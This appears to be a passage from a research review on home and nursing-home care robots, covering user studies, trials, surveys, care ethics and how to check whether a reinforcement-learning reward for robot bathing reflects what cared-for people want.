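In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested a feeding robot that can also offer a drink through a straw and hold a wipe to the user's mouth. It runs on behaviour trees, which are flowcharts of programmed skills. When the user asks in ordinary words for a change, a language model edits the flowchart's settings, and the program checks that the new settings are safe. This control method does not use reinforcement learning to maximise a care reward.

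Two people, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury, tried the feeding robot in their own homes over five days. After a practice meal, each had three more: one while concentrating on the food, one in front of the television and one with a companion. Over the six meals, the robot picked up 106 of 122 bites and delivered 70 of 76. Both people cleared their plates or ate until they were full. The researchers stepped in 18 times, seven of them during the first meal, often because of a damaged marker on the mug or a network fault.

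The users kept changing what they wanted the robot to do. One asked it to feed them as fast as possible, and the other told it not to talk. The person with multiple sclerosis had a companion sitting across from the robot and asked it to move back after every bite so that they could see each other. The person with the spinal cord injury had a companion directly in front and sometimes forgot that the robot was there. A fixed reward for keeping the arm out of the way would have to account for where everyone was sitting.

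Both users rated FEAST above their professional caregivers for control and independence, and one found it easier to tell the robot what they wanted. Average workload was 22 for one user and 7 for the other, well below a typical score of 37. But both users helped design the robot and co-authored the paper, and Ko also co-authored the study of his meals. Their knowledge makes them unusually good at finding faults, but they might rate the robots generously because they are invested in the project. The FEAST users were also comparing years of ordinary care with a few days in which several researchers were on hand.

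Nanavati and colleagues report that most of the feeding robots sold over the last two decades have been discontinued, leaving only Obi and Neater Eater. These products follow preprogrammed movements, so they often miss food or make people strain their necks to reach it, which may be why so few survived. Price and small companies' business troubles could also explain some of the failures. Yet a participant in the interviews for FEAST had used the Winsford feeder, a simple machine that had no cameras and did not learn, for more than 20 years, and stopped only when their second one broke. A robot with limited abilities can be worth keeping for decades if it suits its user.

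### The Stretch robot and people with quadriplegia

Stretch, made by Hello Robot, is a wheeled robot with a thin mast, a telescoping arm and a gripper. Much of the evidence about its use in homes comes from one man, Henry Evans, who has been unable to speak or use his arms and legs since a brain-stem stroke in 2002. He campaigns for assistive robots.

Evans had already used an earlier robot to feed himself at home. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) also reports a laboratory test of that robot with eight people who had difficulty feeding themselves. Evans and his wife Jane had a Stretch robot at home for a couple of weeks in 2021. According to Bell, in *Home is where the robot is*, he used it to scratch his head, feed himself and bring Jane poems he had written. *Robots for Humanity* (Ranganeni, Nguyen and colleagues,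 2024) describes three further one-week sessions in which an occupational therapist helped him use it for everyday activities, chores and social life. Each time he used Stretch, he steered it himself with small head movements.

*Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed study, which took place over seven days in August 2023. Evans wore a motion sensor on a chin strap and moved the robot by tilting or turning his head. He used a button to switch between driving, moving the arm and moving the gripper. A shared-control program could line up the gripper with an object while he decided when to approach and grasp it. Neither the head controls nor the shared-control program used reinforcement learning.

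Evans completed all 17 attempts at tasks the researchers had planned. In 13 of them, nobody had to reset the robot or the room. He got quicker with practice. The approximate times below are calculated from the reductions Padmanabha and colleagues report between his first and last attempts.

| Task | First attempt | Last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Move a blanket, wipe his face, throw away the tissue | 16.5 min | 8.7 min |
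| Feed himself | 9.2 min | 7.3 min |
| Scratch an itch | 8.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Remove a soiled towel | 8.0 min | 4.4 min |

Five minutes is a long time to wait for a scratch, and Assistive Gym would have ended the attempt after 20 seconds. Yet when the researchers asked Evans which jobs he would give to the robot instead of a caregiver, he answered, "Definitely scratching itches." He would have been happy for it to stand next to him all day to do that. He also wanted it to hold a towel to his mouth, feed him soft food, work the blinds and do odd jobs around the room.

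Jane Evans has herself asked, "why robots, when a caregiver can do it ten times faster?" Bell reports her answer, which was that doing things without depending on anyone made a huge difference to her husband's state of mind. She said that robots had given him a reason to live. The couple found Stretch invaluable, though not indispensable, since a nurse or an aide could have done the same jobs.

Shared control gave Evans less to do, but he still agreed that he was in control. With the alignment program switched on, he fetched a can from about three metres away in 70% less time and removed a soiled towel in 46% less. The program left him in charge of the approach and the grasp, so the result doesn't show that he would feel the same about a robot that did the whole job.

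Muscle spasms, shaking legs and looking around the room could make the robot move when Evans didn't intend it to. By the fourth day he had learned to put it into an idle mode in time, and nobody had to reset a planned task after that. UW CREATE (2024), an accessibility research centre at the University of Washington, says that assistive robots like Stretch are expensive, tend to shut down, and take a lot of time to customise.

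On Hello Robot's *People Stories / Henry and Jane* page, Evans describes using every version of the robot from Stretch 1 to Stretch 4. His lasting enthusiasm is better evidence of acceptance than a good rating after one session, though the manufacturer published the account. The evidence also concerns only one household, so counting the four home studies separately would make the support for such robots look broader than it is.

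In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) worked with a 39-year-old man who had been paralysed for 19 years and had never used a robot at home. Fabric sleeves on his forearms picked up faint electrical signals from muscles he could barely move or could not move at all, and a neural network translated the signals into commands. The network learned to recognise his gestures from labelled examples, not from rewards. Other programs helped him by planning routes and aligning the gripper.

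Over 12 days he did 11 kinds of task, including drinking, wiping his face, fetching an energy drink from another room and photographing his aquarium. In the final week, each task took about 2 to 12.5 minutes. When he steered without help from the alignment program, the time he took to get a drink fell by roughly 33 seconds a day. The study needed a good deal of expert support, since a researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot if necessary and typically retrained the gesture recognition twice a day.

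Testing in his home also revealed a kind of failure that seldom appears in laboratory tests. When he asked for a lid, the robot's camera system mistook a two-coloured cup for it, which contributed to the task taking 75 seconds longer than when he steered without assistance. He learned to use more specific phrases, such as "cup with lid", and to put things where the camera could see them, so the system's performance improved partly because he adapted to it. A simulation in which the user never learns would not capture that improvement or the effort it required from him.

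### Wheelchair-mounted arms and caregiver time

Yang and colleagues note that many people have successfully adopted wheelchair-mounted robot arms such as the Jaco and get meaningful daily help from them, although the fixed mounting limits where and in what posture they can use the arms. Users normally steer the arm with a joystick or another control, so its operation doesn't involve a reinforcement-learning return.

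*Evaluation of the JACO robotic arm* (Maheu, Frappier and colleagues, 2011) provides the best-known figure on caregiver time, an estimate that the arm could reduce caregiving time by 41%. This figure is a projection, not the result of a trial that timed caregivers with and without the arm. The users' reports of morning routines lasting several hours suggest that the user may spend much more time than the caregiver saves.

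### A robot that gives reminders

A robot can also provide care without touching anyone. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a Stretch 4 robot that comes into Brian Marquis's living room several times a day. Marquis, who is 59 and lives in New Hampshire, has had a brain injury since a car crash in 2012 and now has dementia. The robot asks whether he wants to exercise and, if he says yes, shows a workout video on its screen. It also reminds him about meals, water, medicine and his evening routine. After he goes into the bathroom, it prompts him to wash.

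A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire runs the robot, and the programmed care protocol hangs on the couple's wall. O'Brien doesn't report whether any part of the system uses reinforcement learning. The robot resembles the one that Yuan and colleagues trained to encourage and instruct simulated people with dementia, but the couple's experience doesn't test that study's reward function.

Brian said that the prompts had "kind of set me free". His wife Brenda, who has disabilities of her own and uses a motorised wheelchair, said the robot had saved her hours of work a day. Much of the benefit for her is being able to leave home. She used to have groceries delivered because she was afraid to leave Brian alone for long, but now she does the shopping herself and can go out to play mahjong.

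The story also has no figures on how often Brian ignores or misunderstands a prompt, or on what happens if he falls while Brenda is out, both of which are important to know. The robot costs nearly $30,000, though the project has public funding. UNH (2026) has since announced that participants and caregivers in further home tests gave positive feedback and found the robot reliable and easy to use, but it gives no numbers.

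The same announcement describes a robot that "ensures that care recipients comply" with its prompts. Compliance would make a tempting reward because it is easy to count, but it can increase either because people remember to take their tablets or because the robot keeps asking until they stop refusing. To distinguish between these, researchers would need to record refusals and what the robot did next.

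### The PARO trial

The home studies have no control groups, so they can't separate the robot's effect from the effect of the researchers' attention. The largest trial that does separate them tested PARO, a furry robot seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes or talks to it. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), Moyle, Jones and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities.

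The researchers randomised whole facilities rather than individual residents, so that residents in different groups would not share a seal. One group of facilities received PARO, a robotic seal, another received the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest continued with usual care. Residents in the two seal groups spent 15 minutes alone with the seal three times a week for ten weeks. The researchers assessed engagement, mood and agitation from video recordings, and staff completed a standard agitation questionnaire.

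| Comparison | Outcome | Difference in favour of PARO (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| PARO or switched-off seal | Looking at the seal | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05) |
| PARO or switched-off seal | Talking to the seal | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40) |
| PARO or usual care | Pleasure, on video | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94) |
| PARO or usual care | Agitation, on video | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) |
| All three groups | Agitation, by questionnaire | No significant difference |

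PARO did better than usual care on some measures of mood and agitation. Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off seal, but the trial did not show that it made them happier or calmer than the switched-off seal did.

PARO's manufacturer describes a simple form of learning from reward, in which the seal tends to repeat whatever it was doing when someone stroked it. Nobody trained it in a care simulator, and the trial reports no return. Still, a designer might choose engagement as a reward for a companion robot, because a camera and a microphone can measure it continuously. In this trial, a large gain in engagement came without a demonstrated gain in mood over the toy. A designer who had compared PARO only with usual care could easily have concluded that the extra engagement caused the residents' pleasure.

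The two agitation results also depend on who measured agitation and when. Video records behaviour during a session, while a questionnaire covers a longer period. A robotic seal could calm someone for a quarter of an hour and have no noticeable effect on the rest of the week. That would still help the resident, but a care home buying the robot might hope for a lasting improvement.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

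Japan has used robots in elder care long enough for economists to compare whole institutions. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) followed Japanese nursing homes over time. When homes adopted robots, they tended to employ more people and have less trouble keeping them. The relationship was strongest for monitoring robots, such as devices that alert staff when a resident is getting out of bed, and for care workers without regular contracts. Staff shifted their effort towards tasks that need a human touch.

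Adoption was also associated with less use of physical restraints and fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores from lying or sitting too long in one position. These outcomes matter more to residents than a robot's success rate. They may have improved because staff who know when someone is getting up have less reason to restrain them, and staff who spend less time checking rooms have more time to turn people in bed.

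The study can't establish this as firmly as a randomised trial could. Following the same homes helps to rule out differences that never change, such as location, but a new manager might buy sensors and discourage restraints in the same year. The data also cover whatever robots the homes bought and used, regardless of how they were programmed, so the results don't test reinforcement learning. The success of a bed sensor is also weak evidence about a robot that washes or feeds people.

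In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes his fieldwork in a Japanese nursing home where staff tried out three robots: the lifting machine Hug, the small humanoid Pepper, and PARO. Each created work for the staff, who had to fetch the robots, start them, explain them to residents, watch over them, clean them and put them away.

The care workers stopped using Hug, a lifting robot, after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took time away from the residents. PARO was more popular, but staff had to supervise its use. One resident kept trying to take off its fur, and another became so attached that she would not eat or go to bed without it. When Pepper led exercise sessions, a care worker had to stand beside it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions so that residents would join in.

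Hug is the clearest case of a robot that did its task but was not accepted. A simulator could have given it a high return for every safe lift, and that return would have accurately measured the lifting, but the task did not include moving the robot along the corridor between two bedrooms. One woman's attachment to PARO is harder to judge, because it would have earned a high reward for engagement even though staff saw that she was missing her dinner.

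Wright's account covers only one home, so it can't show how common these problems are, and a survey of many homes can miss the minutes that workers spend plugging things in. The findings are compatible because monitoring devices stay where they are installed and require little from residents, whereas Hug, PARO and Pepper all needed a worker to accompany them. Robots that bathe or dress people would probably also need a worker with them, as Hug did. The extra work could explain a little of the extra employment, although Lee and colleagues' results on restraints and ulcers suggest that residents also benefited.

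### Studies in progress

Two new studies are following robots in homes for longer, although both concern companionship rather than physical help. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting people aged 65 and over to live for about eight weeks with ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot that gives reminders and suggests activities (UTMB, 2026). The researchers want to learn how people use it, what they find helpful and what doesn't fit into their day. Melissa Morrow, the study's leader, points out that a device can work as designed and "still not be something a person wants to use".

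ElliQ's manufacturer reports that 95% of participants in its programmes felt less lonely. There was no comparison group, so the robot's effect can't be separated from politeness or the attention that came with joining a programme. Some of the novelty should at least have worn off after eight weeks of use.

A Chinese project plans to place robots in 300 to 500 households and follow them for three years. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *和机器人做三年“室友”* ("Three years as a robot's roommate"), report on the first 30 households, all in Hangzhou and most of them made up of older people living alone or without their children. In August 2026, the households received a robot that plays board games with a small arm and a dog-shaped robot that chats and tells stories. Researchers will visit every two months to study changes in social participation, family relationships, health and wellbeing. They will also track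 how often people use the robots, how long they play and at what level.

After a month, most participants could operate the robots without help, but they used the game-playing robot noticeably more than the robot dog. The dog's voice was too quiet for some of them, and it often misunderstood regional accents. People talked to it less after several useless answers. The manufacturers intend to improve the robots in response to such complaints. This is good for the participants, but the robots in the third year may differ a good deal from those in the first, which would make it harder to tell what caused any change in wellbeing.

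About ten years ago, Hangzhou's social welfare centre acquired a group of care robots called A-Tie. Residents enjoyed talking to them at first, but Zhang and Chen report that the conversations became repetitive, the controls were awkward, and the robots stood idle in less than two years. Three years is therefore a sensible length for a study in this city.

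## What cared-for people, families and care workers ask for

Researchers can find some problems by asking people what help they want and how they want it, long before a robot sits idle as Hangzhou's A-Tie robots did. The answers also show how much of good care a reward function could include.

### How much a feeding robot should decide

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues asked ten people with mobility impairments how much of the feeding they would leave to a robot during a meal. The eight men and two women were aged 28 to 57, and most had quadriplegia. In a laboratory, a Jaco robot arm fed them pieces of apple, strawberry and cantaloupe from a fork.

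In the first of two studies, the person named a fruit and the robot decided everything else. Each person had four trials alone and four while eating with their caregiver. They rated voice commands significantly higher than a web page on most questions when alone, but rated the web page higher when eating with their caregiver. One person said that the voice interface interrupted the conversation. People also tended to feel safer at the faster speed when alone and at the slower speed with their caregiver, but the differences in speed ratings were not statistically significant.

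The second study varied who made the decisions. In the low-autonomy mode, the person chose how the fork would enter the fruit, at what angle it would reach the mouth and when it would approach. In three other modes, the robot made one of these decisions and the person made the other two. Each of these three modes also had a trial in which the robot made a planned mistake and then recovered. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of the trials, in which an actor sat in the chair.

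Participants agreed that the low-autonomy mode took more effort than letting the robot decide everything, but they showed no significant preference for handing over one of the decisions. With ten participants, the study was too small to rule out a moderate preference either way. Even the low-autonomy robot planned and carried out its own movements. One participant, who had used an arm with no autonomous features, said that picking up and eating one piece of fruit with it would take about 45 minutes. The average trial in the study took a minute and a half. The results are therefore about sharing decisions with a fairly capable robot, and they don't suggest that people would rather control every joint themselves.

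Participants wanted quite different things. People with more severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy. One of them wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except the speed, because "Everyone feeds themselves in life at different speeds". Another participant preferred an autonomous robot but wanted it to ask him what to do if it failed to pick something up.

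A reward that counted only food delivered would miss nearly all of this. The robot recovered from its deliberate mistakes, so each mode could deliver the same piece of fruit and earn the same undiscounted return. With discounting, some modes would earn different returns, but the differences would not match what people noticed. One deliberate error, a five-second wait after the person opened their mouth, would lower the discounted return, yet none of the participants perceived it as an error. A voice prompt that interrupted a conversation would not lower the return.

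People also judge the same mistake differently depending on who was in control. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes tests in which people with disabilities preferred to steer an assistive robot manually, although this took more effort and was not significantly faster. Their satisfaction hardly depended on how well the task went when they steered, but dropped sharply when the robot made errors while acting on its own. The sample was small, but if the pattern holds, the penalty for dropping a piece of food would have to depend on who was in control.

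### Care scenarios built with the people involved

In *SPARCS*, Madan, Jenamani and colleagues (2022) describe a way to turn people's accounts of their care into problems roboticists can work on. They began with six care recipients, whose disabilities came from strokes, spinal cord injuries and other causes. For each person, they measured strength and range of movement and recorded which of four activities required help: eating, dressing, bathing, and moving between bed and chair. This produced 19 scenarios, and nine occupational therapists then described, step by step, how a human caregiver would handle each. The researchers asked about human care first because people who know caregiving well often have no experience with robots.

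In the scenarios, the right action depends heavily on the person. Morgan (the names are pseudonyms) had a brainstem stroke and needs solid food placed near his lower left molar. His caregiver presses down on his tongue to stop him gagging, so a reward that penalised all force inside the mouth would count against a technique he needs. Jose can barely move their neck and wants the food placed a third of the way into their mouth. They turn towards the caregiver to ask for a bite and open their mouth to consent to it.

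The right action for the same person can also change from one meal to the next. Natalia likes to move her neck as little as possible when she eats in front of the television. When she eats with friends, she wants the robot to bring each bite to a fixed place on her right, where its movements won't distract her. A reward for minimising neck movement would suit her meals in front of the television but not her meals with friends.

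Madan and colleagues also asked 14 people to record the order in which they ate 12 bites of fruit and carrot at each of six meals. A model fitted to these records then generated an order for a seventh meal, and people rated it significantly more satisfying than a random order. Both orders deliver 12 bites, so a reward that only counted bites would score them equally.

The researchers interviewed eight care recipients and two caregivers about problems robots had not yet solved. The care recipients tended to want control near the end of a movement, when the fork has to line up precisely with the food, much as Jonathan Ko sometimes took over the last part of a bite at home.

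Dressing raised a different problem, because a person with a T-shirt halfway over their head may not be able to see or reach a joystick. The same is presumably true of a stop button, so the robot needs another way to recognise a refusal. For transfers, people suggested having a robot help a caregiver operate a hoist and then adjust the person's limbs. If a simulator rewards a humanoid robot for carrying someone unaided, the returns can't reflect that person's preference for the hoist.

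*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study with people who look after older adults professionally or as relatives, friends or neighbours. Over three visits to a test home, participants will teach a pair of Jaco robot arms by moving them through each task. The researchers will choose the tasks for the first two visits, and the caregivers will invent their own for the third.

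The tasks that caregivers invent should show what they want from a robot. Moorman and colleagues plan to measure task completion and the caregivers' workload, trust and acceptance, but the older adults don't take part. A robot taught this way could learn what a daughter wants her father to have for breakfast without anyone asking him what he wants.

### What older people and care workers put first

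Two Korean surveys asked older people and care workers separately. The AgeTech Research Institute at Kyung Hee University ran both in August and September 2026, and Professor Kim Young-sun presented the results at a forum in October. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports these priorities:

| | Older people living at home | Nursing-home workers |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 104 | 115 |
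| Area of greatest demand | Emergencies and safety | Moving and transferring people |
| Function in most demand | Safety checks in the bathroom and while bathing (32.7%) | Walking with people and supporting them to prevent falls (39.1%) |

The workers rated moving and transferring people as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100. Those with musculoskeletal pain particularly wanted robots that would reduce physical strain, for instance by bathing people or turning them in bed. These jobs require a robot to touch someone, and 31.7% of the 104 older people worried about a robot touching their body. The most common worry was that the robot would be hard to use (41.3%), and 29.8% worried that fewer people would visit them.

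The older people surveyed lived at home and the workers were in nursing homes, so the surveys don't show that residents disagree with the workers who look after them. Someone who walks to the bathroom at night has different needs from someone who can't turn over in bed. The organiser also has an interest in the subject, since AgeTech Research Institute's *About the Research Institute* lists fostering "age-friendly emerging industries" among its purposes. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but a survey of demand for robots tends to show which robot people want more clearly than whether they would prefer another member of staff.

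Care workers elsewhere were somewhat less keen on a robot that helps patients into bed than on other care robots. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile videos of four robots: one that delivered supplies, one that helped patients into bed, one that monitored vital signs, and an exoskeleton that helped people walk. On a seven-point scale, caregivers rated the bed robot about 0.3 points less useful than the delivery and monitoring robots. They also judged it less ethical than the exoskeleton, which also touches the patient, so physical contact alone can't explain their reservations.

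These differences were small, and the caregivers liked all four robots. The gap between their approval of a robot and their intention to use one was much larger. In Mexico and Chile, the bed robot's overall rating averaged 6.1, but the intention to use it within the next two years averaged only 3.7, just below the midpoint. Some caregivers may not have expected their employer to buy one. Either way, liking a robot in a video is weak evidence that anyone will use it.

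### Which wishes a simulator could score

Some of these wishes concern quantities that physics software already calculates. For example, Rainbolt and Sathanur (2026) report users' concerns about how much food a robot puts on the spoon, how it handles the utensil and whether it carries the food safely. For other wishes, only the person can say whether they have been met, and some depend on how a family or a care home organises its help. The table sorts the main wishes.

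| Wish | Who raised it | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The right amount of food, carried safely | People who use feeding robots | Simulator: food on the spoon, spills |
| Little neck movement | Natalia, when watching television | Simulator: angle of the neck |
| A suitable speed | People with mobility impairments | Simulator, once the person has chosen a speed |
| Enough force to prevent gagging, and no more | Morgan's caregiver | Simulator, with limits set for Morgan |
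| Control over the meal | People with mobility impairments | The person's own report |
| Comfort with a robot's touch | Older people in Korea | The person's own report |
| Privacy | Nursing-home residents and relatives | Their own reports, and rules about data |
| Continued human company | Older people in Korea | Records of visits, and the person's own report |
| The right to refuse | Nursing-home residents, relatives and staff | What the robot and the staff do after a "no" |

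Even when a simulator can score what people ask for, the right target depends on the person. A simulator can measure that an arm moved at 20 centimetres per second, but not whether that is too fast for someone who is talking to a friend. A team could ask each user for limits on speed and force, then train or adjust the policy to stay within them, as Ye and colleagues did for the one person who tried their bathing robot.

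No physical quantity in current care simulators represents feeling in control. A reward that used the number of decisions a person makes as a substitute would suit only some users, because people like the man who wanted to give one command would feel burdened by more decisions.

Returns also fail to capture wishes about how care is arranged, but for a different reason. Suppose a niece visits her uncle every evening to help him eat, and stops coming once he has a robot. Every meal could earn a perfect return even though he sees her less. The return measures each feeding attempt, but this loss results from having the robot and would occur between attempts.

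*Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) describes a participatory study by Clara Xie, a University of Calgary doctoral student working at the University of Manitoba. Xie is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot, and to the secrets and personal data stored on it, after its owner dies. Her study concerns companionship, but a bathing robot's cameras could record far more intimate material. Someone might refuse help from a robot that washes well because of what could happen to those recordings.

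### Care as a relationship

Many care ethicists would object to scoring care by its results at all. Care ethics grew out of work by Carol Gilligan and Joan Tronto, who emphasised relationships and how people depend on one another. As Londoño and colleagues explain, Aimee van Wynsberghe applied these ideas to robots, arguing that care is a moral practice between people and that automating its tasks does not reproduce it.

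*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) summarises the four values in van Wynsberghe's framework. Attentiveness means noticing what someone needs, responsibility means taking on that need, and competence means meeting it well. Reciprocity is the two-way relationship between the caregiver and the person receiving care. A reinforcement-learning return measures part of competence at best. A nurse washing a patient may notice a bruise or hear about a bad night, and the patient may ask after the nurse's children. A robot could clean the patient's skin just as well without any of this happening.

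Disability scholars and activists often argue that independence means deciding how and when help comes, rather than managing without it. By this standard, feeding someone at the wrong time and in the wrong way is poor help, even if every bite reaches the mouth.

The same idea can also favour a machine, because some people sometimes don't want a relationship with whoever is helping them. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants said, "Sometimes I wanna eat by myself and be by myself", and liked not feeling obliged to talk. Morgan wanted to do more for himself partly to relieve his partner Riley, who is his main caregiver and has barely any time for her own needs. If a robot fed him, Riley might have more time to keep him company.

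In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, eight people with motor impairments also rated a robot above their current feeding systems. The robot averaged 4.75 out of 5 for comfort and 4.5 for independence, compared with 2.88 and 3.25 for their current systems. It fed them successfully in 99 of 100 attempts, with one accidental press of the stop button. But their ratings compared a short laboratory test with everyday life, and they may have wanted to please the researchers.

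The case for a robot may be strongest in the bathroom, where another person's presence can itself be humiliating. But there is little direct evidence that people prefer a robot there, because these studies concern eating, and people who like to eat alone might still want a trusted person to wash them. The Korean survey found that many older people worry about being touched by a robot, but it didn't measure whether they would mind a stranger's touch more.

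The care-ethics objection is therefore a sound reason not to treat a return as a full measure of care. It is less convincing as an argument that a machine's help is always worse than a person's, since people want different amounts of human contact for different tasks. A care home could respect these preferences by offering both kinds of help and recording which one each resident chooses, but only if it keeps enough staff to help those who choose a person.

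### When residents, relatives and staff disagree

Zhong and Schmiedel compared the wishes of people connected with one nursing home. They interviewed five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders, and ran two focus groups. The planned robot would remind residents of therapy sessions and accompany them there, but would not lift or wash anyone. Participants described what mattered to them in each task and then chose three values from a set of 14 cards.

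Everyone agreed that a resident may refuse to go to therapy. The relatives, caregivers, therapists and bystanders all wanted the robot to encourage the resident before accepting a refusal, but the residents did not ask for this. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and doubted that a robot could tell when a few more words would help.

They disagreed more sharply about the walk back. One resident didn't want to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it, so both preferred to return alone. A caregiver replied that some residents can't judge the danger and that safety comes first. On privacy, residents seemed willing to let the robot chat about their hobbies and former jobs, while all three relatives opposed giving it information about the family. Two relatives also wanted the robot to show some authority, whereas residents associated respect with being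 allowed to assert their rights.

Professionals can also disagree with each other. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that uses a camera to detect falls in the bathroom. When the older person asked it to stop filming, medical staff prioritized that request and the person's dignity, while caregivers thought they needed to observe the person to do their job.

A single reward reduces such disagreements to one number. Suppose a designer uses preference learning and shows people two recordings, one in which the robot insists on walking a resident back and one in which it lets the resident go alone. If all eight caregivers choose the first and all five residents choose the second, the usual method gives the first a return 0.47 points higher, the natural logarithm of 8/5.

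That small difference describes the split accurately, since it implies a 62% chance that someone from this group would choose insisting. But a robot that maximises its return would insist every time, just as it would if no residents had been asked. If the designer had recruited nine residents instead of five, the same method would have produced a robot that never insisted, even with a resident who was likely to fall. The robot's behaviour would depend on how many people of each kind happened to take part.

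Giving each group a fixed weight would remove that accident, but somebody would still have to choose the weights. In another study that Zhong and Schmiedel describe, caregivers and care recipients named the social values that mattered to them in care robots, and experts from the care and robot industries then ranked those values. The experts ranked technological innovation and benefits to labour and health highest, and autonomy lower. Residents might well have ranked them differently.

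A separate reward for each resident would help with differences like those between Natalia and Jose, but it would not settle a dispute between a resident and the caregiver responsible for her, because both have views about the same walk. Draper and Sorell asked older people and family and professional caregivers in several countries about conflicts of this kind. Participants generally prioritized the older person's autonomy, except when safety was at risk.

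That answer is a rule with an exception, which a weighted sum expresses poorly. A care home could instead make the robot accept every "no" except in dangerous situations that the resident and staff have agreed on beforehand. The resident and staff would still have to decide how likely a fall must be before the robot may override a "no".

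## How to test whether a return predicts care outcomes

When residents and staff want different things from a robot, no return can match everyone's judgement, but a study can still test whether a particular return predicts outcomes for particular people. Bed bathing is a good task for such a study because Assistive Gym includes a published reward for it, washing involves long contact with bare skin, and a bath can hurt, chill or embarrass someone even if it gets them clean.

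### Stating the use and choosing the outcomes

The team should start by writing down the decision that the return will inform, along with the robot, the washcloth and the people to be washed. For example, a team might plan to use the average undiscounted return over 1,000 simulated baths to choose between finished policies for washing people's arms and legs in bed. The people might be adults who can't wash themselves because of paralysis, painful joints or dementia. A good result would support using this return to choose between policies for these people, but not to decide whether the robot is better than a care worker.

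Care recipients, relatives and care workers then choose the outcomes, before designers write the reward. Designers who write the reward first will be tempted to judge the robot by whatever their simulator already calculates. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for relying on coarse measures such as the percentage of debris removed.

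Such a measure can easily miss what bothers people. In *RABBIT*, Madan, Valdez and colleagues (2024) tested a robot that washes, rinses and dries a forearm with programmed movements. Eleven of the 12 participants had no mobility limitations. The other, who had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years, was bothered most by the soap and water left underneath the arm. A score based only on the side of the arm facing the camera could have been perfect despite this residue.

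Choosing the outcome early also stops the team from trying many outcomes and reporting the one that fits best. If a return predicts none of ten independent outcomes, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will correlate with it at the usual 5% significance level.

The groups should meet separately at first, because a resident may not want to contradict the nurse who washes her. Together they then choose one main outcome, a few others, and a short list of unacceptable events. If they can't agree, care recipients should decide what happens to their own bodies, and the team should publish the disagreement. Suppose the main outcome they choose is how willing the person would be to have the same wash again, rated from 0 to 100, and the unacceptable events are pressing hard enough to hurt and continuing after a refusal.

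### Eight cheap checks on the reward

The team can check a draft reward for faults before training a robot on it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight sanity checks and applies them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. The table adapts the checks to bathing.

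| Check | A bathing reward that fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe hints | Points for holding the washcloth near the arm | Define the score for the bath separately from hints that speed up learning, and report both |
| Preferences in the wrong order | A painful, unfinished wash scores higher than no wash | Change the reward until it agrees with people |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | Bathing scores higher than not bathing even if it often hurts people | Ask what risk people accept and work back to the penalty |
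| Learnable loophole | Points for each approach, so the robot keeps backing off and approaching again | Remove the reward for the trick |
| Missing outcome | Nothing about leftover soap or feeling cold | Add it |
| Double counting | Force and pressure penalties that both apply to one hard press | Remove the overlap |
| Tuning by trial and error | Designers adjust the weights until training goes well | Change the reward only to measure the outcome better |
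| Incomplete description | No discount factor, time step or rule for when a bath ends | Publish all of them |

Assistive Gym's bathing reward would probably fail the first check because it combines points for wiping with points for moving closer to the body in a single total.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave the crash the higher return. A bathing team can make a similar comparison. For example, a robot might earn 5 points for each marker it wipes off the arm and lose 0.05 points, the weight used in Assistive Gym, for each newton of force above 10 at every 0.1-second step. If it wipes off ten markers and then presses on the forearm with 110 newtons for half a second, which is enough to hurt, it earns 50 points and loses 25, for a return of 25.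 A robot that never moves scores 0. The painful, unfinished wash therefore gets the higher return, even though most people would not prefer it to no wash at all.

The third check asks how much risk the reward tolerates. Say that the designer adds a penalty of 1,000 points for a painful press, so the bad wash now scores −975, and that a complete, painless wash scores 150. A policy that hurts people in a share *h* of its baths has an average return of

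150 × (1 − h) − 975 × h

This is zero when *h* is about 13%, so the reward ranks a robot that hurts one person in eight above one that stays still. If people would accept one painful press in 1,000 baths, the penalty would have to be nearly 150,000 points. The driving rewards were even more lenient by human standards. According to Knox and colleagues, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine.

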